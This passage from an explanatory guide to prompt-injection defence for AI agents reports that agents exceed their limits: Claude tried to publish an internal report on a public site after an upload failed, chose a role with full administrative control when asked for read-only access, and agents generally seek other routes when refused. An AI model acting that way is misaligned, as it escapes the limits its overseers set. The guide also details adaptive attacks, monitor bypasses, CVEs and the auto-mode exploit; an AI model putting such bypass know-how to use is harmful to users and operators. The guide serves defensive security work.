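The tests above mostly used attacks that existed before the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran the test mentioned earlier, in which attacks tuned to each of 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The 12 included defences against jailbreaks as well as prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power, as is standard in security research. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four types:

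- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to find changes to the text that make the attack stronger.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its texts succeed.
- Search attacks repeatedly alter the most promising texts and keep the best versions.
- Human attackers revise their texts by trial and error. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

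All four repeat the same cycle of trying texts, scoring the results and using the best ones to produce the next batch.

In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text had similar results. Participants in the contest also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the repeated request.

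One successful injected text presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help against this. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 also often treated injected instructions as requirements of the job. The model still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

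Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

The newer methods have faced very different kinds of attacker:

| Method | Who attacked it, and how | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Nasr and colleagues, with search and a human contest | Above 95% with search |
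| DataSentinel | Datta and colleagues, with text optimised against the detector | 100% in their example |
| Mock tool calls | Gros and Gleave, with an automated attacker over seven rounds | 1% to 100%, depending on the model and task |
| PISanitizer | Its own developers, with six attacks designed to evade it | 0% to 4% |
| SONAR | Its own developers, with three attacks designed to evade it | 0% to 2.4% |
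| INFUSE's labels, warnings, paraphrasing and guard models | Nguyen and colleagues, with a fixed set of 20 attacks | About 14% to 44% on average |

Zhong and colleagues likewise report that Rennervate withstood their own adaptive attacks. Such results are some evidence, but developers have little incentive to break their own work. The automated attacks on PISanitizer and SONAR were also gradient-based, a type that Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable against language models. They recommend methods that work directly with the wording, such as reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. The attacks' low success rates against the two sanitisers may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to strong defences. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a highly motivated attacker who knows how SONAR works might get past it.

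### The case for imperfect filters

Nasr and colleagues say they studied whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Developers who use filters can reply that most attackers don't have a research team. The injections that Google and Forcepoint found on public web pages were mostly unsophisticated, and some reused the same templates. A filter that stops 99% of copied attacks is still useful, and it also forces more capable attackers to spend time on testing, when their failed attempts may expose them.

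Making attacks harder to develop is less effective if attackers can share the work. PISanitizer's code is public, so an attacker could practise on a private copy without alerting anyone. A text that gets past it could then work at every company that uses it, at least until the developers respond.

At the furniture shop, a filter that stops nine in ten fraudulent refund requests would cut the attacker's average return from $50 to $5 per email, which is still a good profit. If the shop also limited refunds to $200, the average return would fall to 20 cents. That might still be profitable for a criminal who sends the same text to thousands of shops, but it wouldn't justify spending a day getting past this shop's filter.

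## Allow-listing the actions the model may trigger

Even a screened message can carry an injection, so the furniture shop also has to limit what its assistant can do after reading one. The most direct way is a monitor, which checks each tool call against fixed rules before the software carries it out. If a message causes the assistant to request a $5,000 refund to a stranger's account, the monitor uses the order number in the tool call to look up the card that paid, and blocks the refund because the account doesn't match. The monitor doesn't process the message itself, so rewording the message won't get the same call past it.

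Unlike an email, a tool call has a fixed form, so a programmer can write exact rules about its parts. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents under indirect injection, comes with a monitor whose rules use the tool's name, its arguments, its estimated cost, and the state of the session, such as whether the agent has read untrusted text. The rules can also use an injection detector's output, but rules that do so are only as reliable as the detector.

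The rules have to cover every tool that could produce the same effect, because agents look for another route when software refuses their first attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes this behavior, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use of its coding agent. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. At the shop, a rule against emailing customer data to strangers would achieve little if the assistant could also paste the data into a supplier's shared spreadsheet.

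### Two lists that failed

An allow-list refuses any action its author didn't think of, while a deny-list permits it. MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, has a shell tool that lets a model run commands on the operating system. It used a deny-list to check each command for patterns the developers considered unsafe before running it. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that an attacker could get harmful commands past this check, for instance through a document the agent was summarising.

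A shell accepts many ways of writing the same command, so the developers could not reliably recognise harmful commands by how they were written. The CERT Coordination Center calls this kind of filtering "inherently fragile" and recommends strict allow-lists, minimal permissions and a sandbox. It published its warning more than six weeks after notifying the vendor and had received no statement by then. OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10.

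Allow-lists can fail too. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offered a mode in which the agent could run listed commands without asking the user. According to *CVE-2026-22708* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 2.3 also ran certain commands built into the shell that were neither on the list nor approved by the user. An injection could use these commands to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read, and so influence what a trusted command did.

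Cursor's allow-list relied on two false assumptions: that it covered everything the agent could run, and that an approved command always does the same thing. GitHub, which registered the flaw, scored its severity at 7.2 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* includes an official assessment from January 2026 that found no exploitation but rated the potential technical impact as "total".

A shell is hard to monitor because it can do almost anything. The shop's assistant doesn't need a shell, so its developer can give it narrow tools instead, such as one that refunds an order and accepts only an order number and an amount.

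### Four levels of rules

A developer can start with a list of permitted tools and add stricter rules until the remaining harm is tolerable.

| Level | Rule at the furniture shop | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | The assistant can look up orders, issue refunds and send email, and nothing else | Take a $5,000 refund or have customer records sent to any address |
| Argument checks | Refunds can't exceed $200 and go only to the card that paid | Trigger refunds on other people's orders, or have records sent to another customer |
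| Permissions tied to the request | The assistant can refund only the current customer's orders and write only to that customer | Get a refund for a lamp without returning it |
| Confidentiality rule | After opening a customer's record, the assistant can't write to anyone else | Put false statements in a permitted email |

Programmers easily get argument checks wrong. They might assume that the recipient field holds a single address, that a web address belongs to whichever company's name appears in it, or that a file path stays inside the folder it starts with. An attacker can break each of these assumptions. A safer check converts the argument to a standard form, splits any list into single items, and then compares each item in full with the permitted values.

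An argument can also be valid in general but wrong for the task. The shop writes to thousands of customers, so a general check would accept any customer's address. A permission tied to the request covers only what the current task needs. If the manager asks for a sales summary to be emailed to Maria, the assistant can email only Maria until the task is over.

The monitor must work out what the request permits. *CapLite* (2026) does this without using a model to write rules. It reads the published description of each tool that can change something, and sets aside arguments that hold free text, dates or choices from a fixed list. It treats every other argument, such as a recipient or an account number, as a source of authority, and refuses the call unless the value exactly matches one the user supplied. The text of a message remains unconstrained, so an injection could still change what Maria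 reads.

*ROPE* (2026) does use a model, but only on trusted input. The model decides the scope of the task from the user's request, and ordinary code turns that decision into rules about where each sensitive value may come from. Separate software labels the origin of every text the agent reads, and the monitor checks the sensitive arguments of each call that would change something against these rules. ROPE permits all read-only calls, whereas CapLite refuses a lookup if the user didn't state its destination. Permitting all read-only calls makes research easier, but a request for a web page can carry data to an attacker.

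Both systems judge each argument of a tool call separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) explains why rules for whole tool calls are too coarse. Suppose the manager wants a summary of a supplier's web page sent to Maria. A monitor that refused every call influenced by untrusted text would refuse this email, because the summary comes from the web page. The paper's system, PACT, gives each argument a role. Untrusted text can fill an argument whose role is content, such as the body of the email, but not one that sets a target, a command or a credential.

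This approach works badly when the right value comes from an untrusted document. If the manager tells the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, the account number is in the invoice, not the request, so a strict monitor would block the payment. The manager could type the number, or the shop could keep a list of verified supplier accounts, but somebody would still have to check each new supplier.

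The shop's requests also come from strangers. A customer could ask for a refund on a neighbour's order, and a monitor that took its permissions from the message would allow it. A customer's permissions should instead come from the login and the order database, so that the message can trigger only actions the customer is entitled to take.

The confidentiality rule covers data that a permitted recipient shouldn't receive. If the manager asks the assistant to write to a fabric supplier about a late delivery, the supplier becomes a permitted recipient, and an injection in the correspondence could make the assistant add customers' addresses to the email. To prevent this, the monitor blocks all messages to outsiders once the assistant has opened a customer's record. This crude rule would also stop the assistant from giving a courier the phone number of a customer waiting for a sofa, but the shop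 could add an exception that lets that courier receive phone numbers.

### Credentials and per-user scope

A monitor can contain mistakes, so the systems behind it should also restrict what the agent can do. An agent acts with credentials, the passwords or keys that other systems accept as proof of permission. If the furniture shop's assistant uses a database account that can read all 50,000 customer records, one missing rule in the monitor exposes all of them. If it instead used a temporary credential that covered only the logged-in customer's record, the database itself would reject requests for any other.

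With only one $10 record within reach, the earlier estimate of the expected harm from stolen records falls from $100,000 a month to $2.

Refunds can have a second limit in the same way. If the payment provider enforces the $200 maximum and accepts no more than 600 refunds a day from the assistant, the worst permitted loss falls from $3 million a day to $120,000. Refunds could go only to cards that had paid for something, so a thief would need real orders to profit. On a busy day, some customers would have to wait for staff to process their refunds.

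Agents may request more access than they need. Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A separate automated check caught the mismatch. A credential that can't create new roles would have prevented the mistake.

The credentials should also stay out of the model's context. If ordinary software attaches them after the monitor has approved a call, no injection can make the model reveal them.

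### Choosing from fixed actions

If there are only a few possible actions, the developer can limit the model to choosing one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern and compare the model to a switch statement, which runs one of several listed branches of code. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or refer the customer to the settings page for passwords or for payment details.

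1. The model reads the customer's message and picks an action from the list.
2. Ordinary software carries out the action.
3. The software shows the result to the customer, and the model never sees it.

Because nothing returns to the model after it triggers an action, an injection in a delivery note or a product page cannot reach it. As with the list of accepted requests, an injection in the customer's own message can at most make the model pick the wrong item on the allow-list, as long as the system deletes the message before a model writes any reply.

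Every action on the list must either be safe even if an attacker triggers it or require the customer's confirmation. Some designs let the model fill in values, such as an order number in a prepared database query. Those values need the same checks as the arguments of any other tool call.

The pattern rules out any task in which one step depends on the result of another. For example, a customer might ask for a replacement if the sofa is in stock and a refund if it isn't. The model could start the stock lookup but would never receive the result, so the developer would have to write a combined action for that request or pass the request to staff. Agents that need more freedom can commit to a plan of several steps before they read untrusted text.

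### A test of four monitors

Most published evidence for monitors comes from developers evaluating their own systems. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four monitors with prompt-based defences under the same conditions, using 13 tasks for an agent with 12 simulated tools. Five tools read content such as email, files and web pages, and could return an injection. The other seven changed something, for example by sending email, deleting a file, running a command or adjusting an industrial control.

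The monitors correspond roughly to the levels above. One checks only the tool's name, and two others, one simple and one hardened, also check the arguments. The strictest combines permissions tied to the request with the confidentiality rule. A separate program checked whether the attacker's goal had been carried out, independently of the defences. Two of the authors labelled 200 attack episodes by hand, and each agreed with the program in at least 96% of cases about whether the model had proposed the attacker's call.

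Two open-weight Qwen2.5 models acted as the agent, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. For each defence, each model ran 156 attack episodes and 78 harmless ones. Each cell in the next table gives the smaller model's result first.

| Defence | Attacker's goal carried out | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 86% | 50%, 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65%, 55% | 59%, 100% |
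| Warning and spotlighting | 42%, 40% | 54%, 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 10%, 0% | 37%, 100% |
| List of tool names | 42%, 67% | 78%, 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10%, 21% | 73%, 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9%, 22% | 68%, 95% |
| Request-bound permissions and confidentiality rule | 1.3%, 7.7% | 71%, 99% |
| The same, with spotlighting and a detector | 0%, 0% | 44%, 100% |

The strictest monitor refused nearly all of the attacker's calls but didn't make the models less susceptible to injection, and they still proposed those calls in 64% and 84% of episodes. All the attacks that got through were in one task, where the user asked for a report on pressure readings and the injected instruction was to write a false one. The monitor permitted the call because the user had asked for a report. The smaller model wrote the false report in 2 of its 12 episodes of this task, and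 the larger model did so in all 12. More argument checks wouldn't help, because a fixed rule can't determine whether a report is true.

The monitors barely reduced the number of tasks the larger model completed, and they helped the smaller model complete more. Without a monitor, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of the episodes with no attacker. The strictest monitor blocked those actions, and the model's completion rate in such episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

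With the larger model, the detector did better than the strictest monitor. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed every harmless task. But the detector was the same model as the agent, prompted to classify text, and with the smaller model it let 10% of attacks through and reduced completion of harmless tasks to 37%. Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that after ten attempts with the best of their attack types, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time against the smaller model's detector and never against the larger model's. Against the strictest monitor, the attacker would succeed 8% of the time with either model.

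None of the attacks were adapted to the defence. This matters more for a detector than for a monitor, because an attacker who revises the text might learn to fool the detector, as happened with many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. To get past a monitor, the attacker has to find a harmful tool call that the rules permit.

Some monitors leave many such calls. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants of malicious tool calls, which write their arguments in different ways, and checked which of them each monitor would admit:

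- The list of tool names admitted 27.
- The simple argument checks admitted 18.
- The hardened argument checks admitted 6.
- The strictest monitor admitted 1.

Hardening made no clear difference in the runs with real models, because the attacks didn't vary the way the arguments were written. In a simulation where the attacker did vary it and had up to 25 attempts, attacks succeeded 85% of the time against the simple checks and 31% against the hardened ones. A shop that tested its monitor only with standard attacks could easily conclude that the simple checks were good enough.

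Another simulation assumed a model that always obeys the attacker. With the list of allowed tool names, attacks succeeded in 92% of episodes, and 62% of episodes included a severe action such as changing an industrial control. With the strictest monitor, attacks succeeded in 23% of episodes, and none involved a severe action. The monitor needs a complete set of rules to work this well. When each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, the average simulated harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

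These results come from a single preprint that tested two small models, so they are weak evidence about current commercial ones. The researchers wrote all the tasks. The strictest monitor's permissions were identical to the test's definition of an authorised action, so its near-perfect score on everything except false reports is partly a result of the test's design. A real developer has to work out the right permissions and will get some wrong. The program that judged the attacks counted a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

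### Asking a person to approve

Fixed rules can't settle every case. If the furniture shop caps automatic refunds at $200, someone has to decide whether to refund a broken $900 table. If one refund in ten exceeds the limit, staff would review 60 requests a day, which takes an hour at one minute each. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, and never allowing some.

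People who see a stream of harmless requests tend to stop checking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything, although a developer may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

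An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through the session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

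Anthropic used the study to promote an automated alternative. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers might be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in real work, though in reviews of finished code. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The proposed changes hadn't become smaller, so easier work doesn't seem to explain the trend. The study doesn't establish how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

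An approval prompt can also give the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action went ahead under automatic approval, often because users had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

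Users who tire of approval prompts also write rules to avoid them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules permitted any Python program, which is close to permitting everything.

The shop could improve the prompts its staff see by replacing the raw tool call with the order, the card that will receive the money, the amount, and a photograph of the damage. Staff should also see the customer's original message, because the assistant's summary may repeat the attacker's claims. Even so, if the assistant follows one fraudulent request a month, as estimated earlier, staff would see about 1,800 requests for each fraudulent one.

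### Repeated requests and an approval budget

An attacker who controls the model can make it send malicious requests repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of them, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 gets through is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Reviewers make more mistakes when they are tired, which raises the chance further.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this effect. No people took part, and the formula for the reviewer is an assumption:

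$$h=0.9\times\max(0.3,\ 1-0.3L)\times 0.93^{k}$$

Here $h$ is the chance that the reviewer catches a malicious request, $L$ is the average number of harmless requests per task, and $k$ is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With $L$ at 0.6, the reviewer catches the first malicious request 74% of the time, and the rate falls to 36% after ten earlier ones.

In the simulation, when the attacker controlled the model and human approval was used without a monitor, severe actions occurred in every episode. They occurred in 92.6% of episodes even when the simulated reviewer never tired. Adding human approval for severe actions to the strictest monitor made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked all of them.

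Requiring approval helped when it covered actions that the rules permitted but couldn't classify as safe or harmful, such as sending an email after the agent had read untrusted text. With the strictest monitor, this reduced the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and generated 0.57 requests to the reviewer per harmless task. The method depends on taint tracking, which records which sessions contain untrusted text. When the tracking failed in the simulation, the benefit disappeared, but the monitor still blocked severe actions.

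An approval budget limits repeated requests. Once an episode reaches a fixed number of requests, the software automatically denies any more. The next table gives the simulated results for human approval without a monitor.

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
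| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed reviewer, but the budget is easy to add. The shop could allow two requests per conversation and send the whole conversation to staff after that. It should also set a daily limit per customer, since an attacker could otherwise start a new conversation for every attempt. A customer with three broken chairs might reach the limit and have to wait.

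Asking for approval less often can also be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), also a modelling study, treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that a system that escalates more actions can do worse than one that escalates fewer, because the reviewer is tired by the time a dangerous request arrives.

### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Tools that can't change anything, such as text search, run without a check. Most other actions that the user's rules don't cover go to a classifier, a model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether it fits what the user wanted. Anthropic suspends users' rules that would let any code run, but acknowledges that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete. After the classifier refuses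 three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers, far more than the people did. Willison accepts that it is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11%. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% in a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

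Auto mode did better in a test of indirect prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The models' own resistance probably explains most of this result, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode. The attackers had also tuned their texts against an older model, not against auto mode.

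Later that month, however, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), described a successful targeted attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. In 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, a request to summarise a website ended with Claude Code running an attacker's program. The classifier approved the commands that led to the program running, and in a few runs it then blocked Claude's attempt to stop the program.

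Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later added the correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack exploited the agent's environment. The classifier judged a command without accounting for everything the command would load and run. Cursor's allow-list failed for a similar reason, although it used fixed rules instead of a model.

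Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It has also added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. Hard denies differ from a monitor that refuses a fixed tool call, because the classifier still has to recognise the action.

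Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended coding agents in a sandbox that has restricted network access and contains no private files, keys or cloud credentials. If the classifier approves the wrong command, the attacker's program can damage the files in the sandbox, but there are no credentials there for it to steal.

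## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can damage, but an attacker can still choose what the agent does inside it. A developer can prevent much of that by having the system decide which actions a task needs before any model reads text an attacker could have written. These designs split the agent into a part that chooses the actions and reads only trusted text (an input restriction) and a part that reads untrusted text but can't act (an output constraint). Unlike the action-selector pattern, they let a model use the result of one step in a later one.

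### Plan-then-execute

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the simplest version, plan-then-execute, with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. Before it opens the calendar, the model commits to two tool calls:

1. Read today's calendar entries.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank for now.

Ordinary software then carries out these calls and blocks any others. Suppose a stranger has sent the user an invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward the schedule to the stranger. The model reads the description when it writes the body of the email, but by then the plan already names the boss as the recipient and allows no other email. The injection can still alter the body, for example by making the model leave out a meeting or add a sentence asking the boss to approve a payment. The boss would receive that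 request from the user's address.

Fixing the plan protects only the values written into it. A user might ask the assistant to tell his regular collaborators that he will be on vacation, without naming them. The assistant then has to work out who they are from recent meetings and emails, and it might include an attacker who has sent enough invitations.

The request used to make the plan also has to be trustworthy. At the furniture shop, the manager could safely ask the assistant to email today's delivery list to Maria in the warehouse, since an injection in a delivery note could garble the list but not send it elsewhere. But if the assistant based its plan on a customer's email, an attacker could ask for a harmful plan. For customers' messages, the developer has to write the plan, and the model can only fill in missing details.

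### The dual-model pattern

In plan-then-execute, the model that makes the plan may later read untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping the two jobs apart. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them and stores it under names such as VAR1. These names are symbolic variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing what they contain. A request to summarise the latest email would work like this:

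1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller replaces the name with the actual email and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

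An injection in the email can make the quarantined model write anything, so the user may get a false summary. But the injection can't make the privileged model call a tool, because that model receives only the names.

Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

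### Answers that can't carry an instruction

The privileged model often needs to know something about the text it can't read. Willison allowed one exception for this, letting the quarantined model pick from a fixed set of categories, provided ordinary code checks the answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to large collections of files in a pattern called map-reduce, named after a method for dividing work among many computers. In their example, an assistant must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. If an ordinary agent read all the files, instructions in one of them could cause it to open other files and email their contents to the attacker. Instead, the software gives each file to a separate quarantined model, which outputs only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the file is an invoice. The software then collects the files marked "yes" for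 the email. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could do the same by submitting a genuine-looking invoice. The model that writes the email should not read the files or even their names, since an attacker may have chosen the names too.

An attacker may be able to make a yes-or-no answer false, but can't use it to give the next model a new instruction, because the developer decided in advance what each answer would mean. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, which is one bit for yes or no and about 3.5 bits for a whole-number score from 0 to 10. A 200-character note can carry over 1,300 bits if each character can be any of the 95 on a standard keyboard, which is plenty for an instruction.

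The next table shows the difference for a model that reads the shop's mail and reports to a planner with a refund tool.

| What the planner receives | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Yes or no: is this a complaint? | Hide a complaint or invent one |
| A score from 0 to 10: how satisfied is the customer? | Make the score too high or too low |
| A category: refund, delivery, complaint or other | Have the message handled as the wrong kind |
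| A free-text summary | Any of the above, or tell the planner to issue a refund |

Numbers are safe only if the developer limits how many there are and how large they can be. The list 82, 69, 70, 85, 78, 68 spells "REFUND" in the standard numbering of characters, so a long enough list could contain a whole sentence. A single number with no upper limit could also encode one.

### Five designs for a file-search assistant

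Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several of these designs for an assistant that organises files on a user's computer. The user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, or to sort the Downloads folder into categories. The attacker controls the contents and names of one or more files.

| Design | What the assistant can do | What a malicious file can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open shell | In principle, any of the tasks, though it may delete files by mistake | Run any command |
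| Shell with the user's approval | The same, but the user has to confirm many obscure commands | Disguise a harmful command as a harmless one |
| Fixed list of actions | Only what the programmer foresaw, with little ability to search by meaning | Nothing, because the model never reads the files |
| Plan fixed in advance | Tasks in which no command depends on an earlier result | Misuse the planned commands |
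| A quarantined model for each file | Tasks that split into one simple question per file | Get itself put in the wrong place |

The fourth design is weaker than it looks. If the plan permits only the commands for finding and moving files, an injection could still have the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A plan that also fixed the destination folder would prevent this, but the injection could still affect which files ended up there.

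Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer quarantined models for this assistant where the task allows it. These models are well suited to sorting files into known categories. Renaming songs by artist and title, another of the paper's examples, is harder because the model has to output text. The controller could put the new name in a variable, but any model that later read the folder would also read that name.

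### CaMeL: a generated program with labels on its data

The dual-model pattern prevents an attacker from choosing the actions, but not the values the actions use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and puts the address in a variable. If an attacker has added an injection to the notes, the variable may contain the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

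DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps track of where each value came from. Willison follows a similar request, to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model, which has read only the request, writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the last email, has a quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
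2. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value. The email came from outside, so it is untrusted. The address came from the email, so it is untrusted too. The subject and body are part of the program, so they are trusted.
3. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that says the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one the user's policies already recognise, the email goes out. If not, the system can ask the user to approve it.

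An attacker who substitutes his own address would therefore trigger a question to the user, but this policy would let the email through if he substituted the address of another known contact. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, can also record who is allowed to read a piece of data, so a stricter policy could stop a confidential document from going to the wrong colleague.

The split may also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the larger model would then never receive the user's email.

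### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill, in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) environments. It plants injections in the data that the agent's tools return, and pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security tests. A program then checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's.

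In the CaMeL paper's own tests, the guarantee came with only a small drop in completed tasks, from 84% for an undefended agent to 77% with CaMeL. Later tests have been less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but when there was no attack, it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The adapter may have lowered CaMeL's score, and the researchers were promoting a rival system.

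Results also depend on how well the developer has documented the tools. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, got reasonable results only after adding a full description of each tool's output, as CaMeL's designers had done. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

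Much of CaMeL's security comes from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and in one category of tests, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

A fixed program can still let an attacker control the agent, as one failure without the checks shows. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions without changing the program.

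### FIDES: letting the planner look at some of the data

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the planner more freedom. FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if reading the result would make the planner's context less trustworthy. The planner can read all other results directly. It can also open a hidden variable, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the policies restrict what it can do afterward.

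Each piece of data has two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. A text that combines two sources can go only to people allowed to read both:

$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}$$

Suppose only Maria and the furniture shop's manager can read a supplier's contract, and only Maria and the accountant can read the price list. A summary of both can then go only to Maria.

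FIDES enforces two basic policies with these labels. An action with consequences can go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A message can go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. Developers can require either or both, depending on the tool.

Costa and colleagues show how this could work for a user who wants the agent to check his last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to his calendar:

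1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides them in a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and can return only true or false.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If it is true, a quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can add a false meeting to the calendar, but can't make the agent send an email. The planner's context now contains one bit of untrusted data, so the developer has to write a policy that allows it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because they found it unnecessary for most of AgentDojo's tasks.

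With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 real attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. None succeeded against either when the checks were on. The next table shows the share of tasks each system completed without an attack.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
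| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

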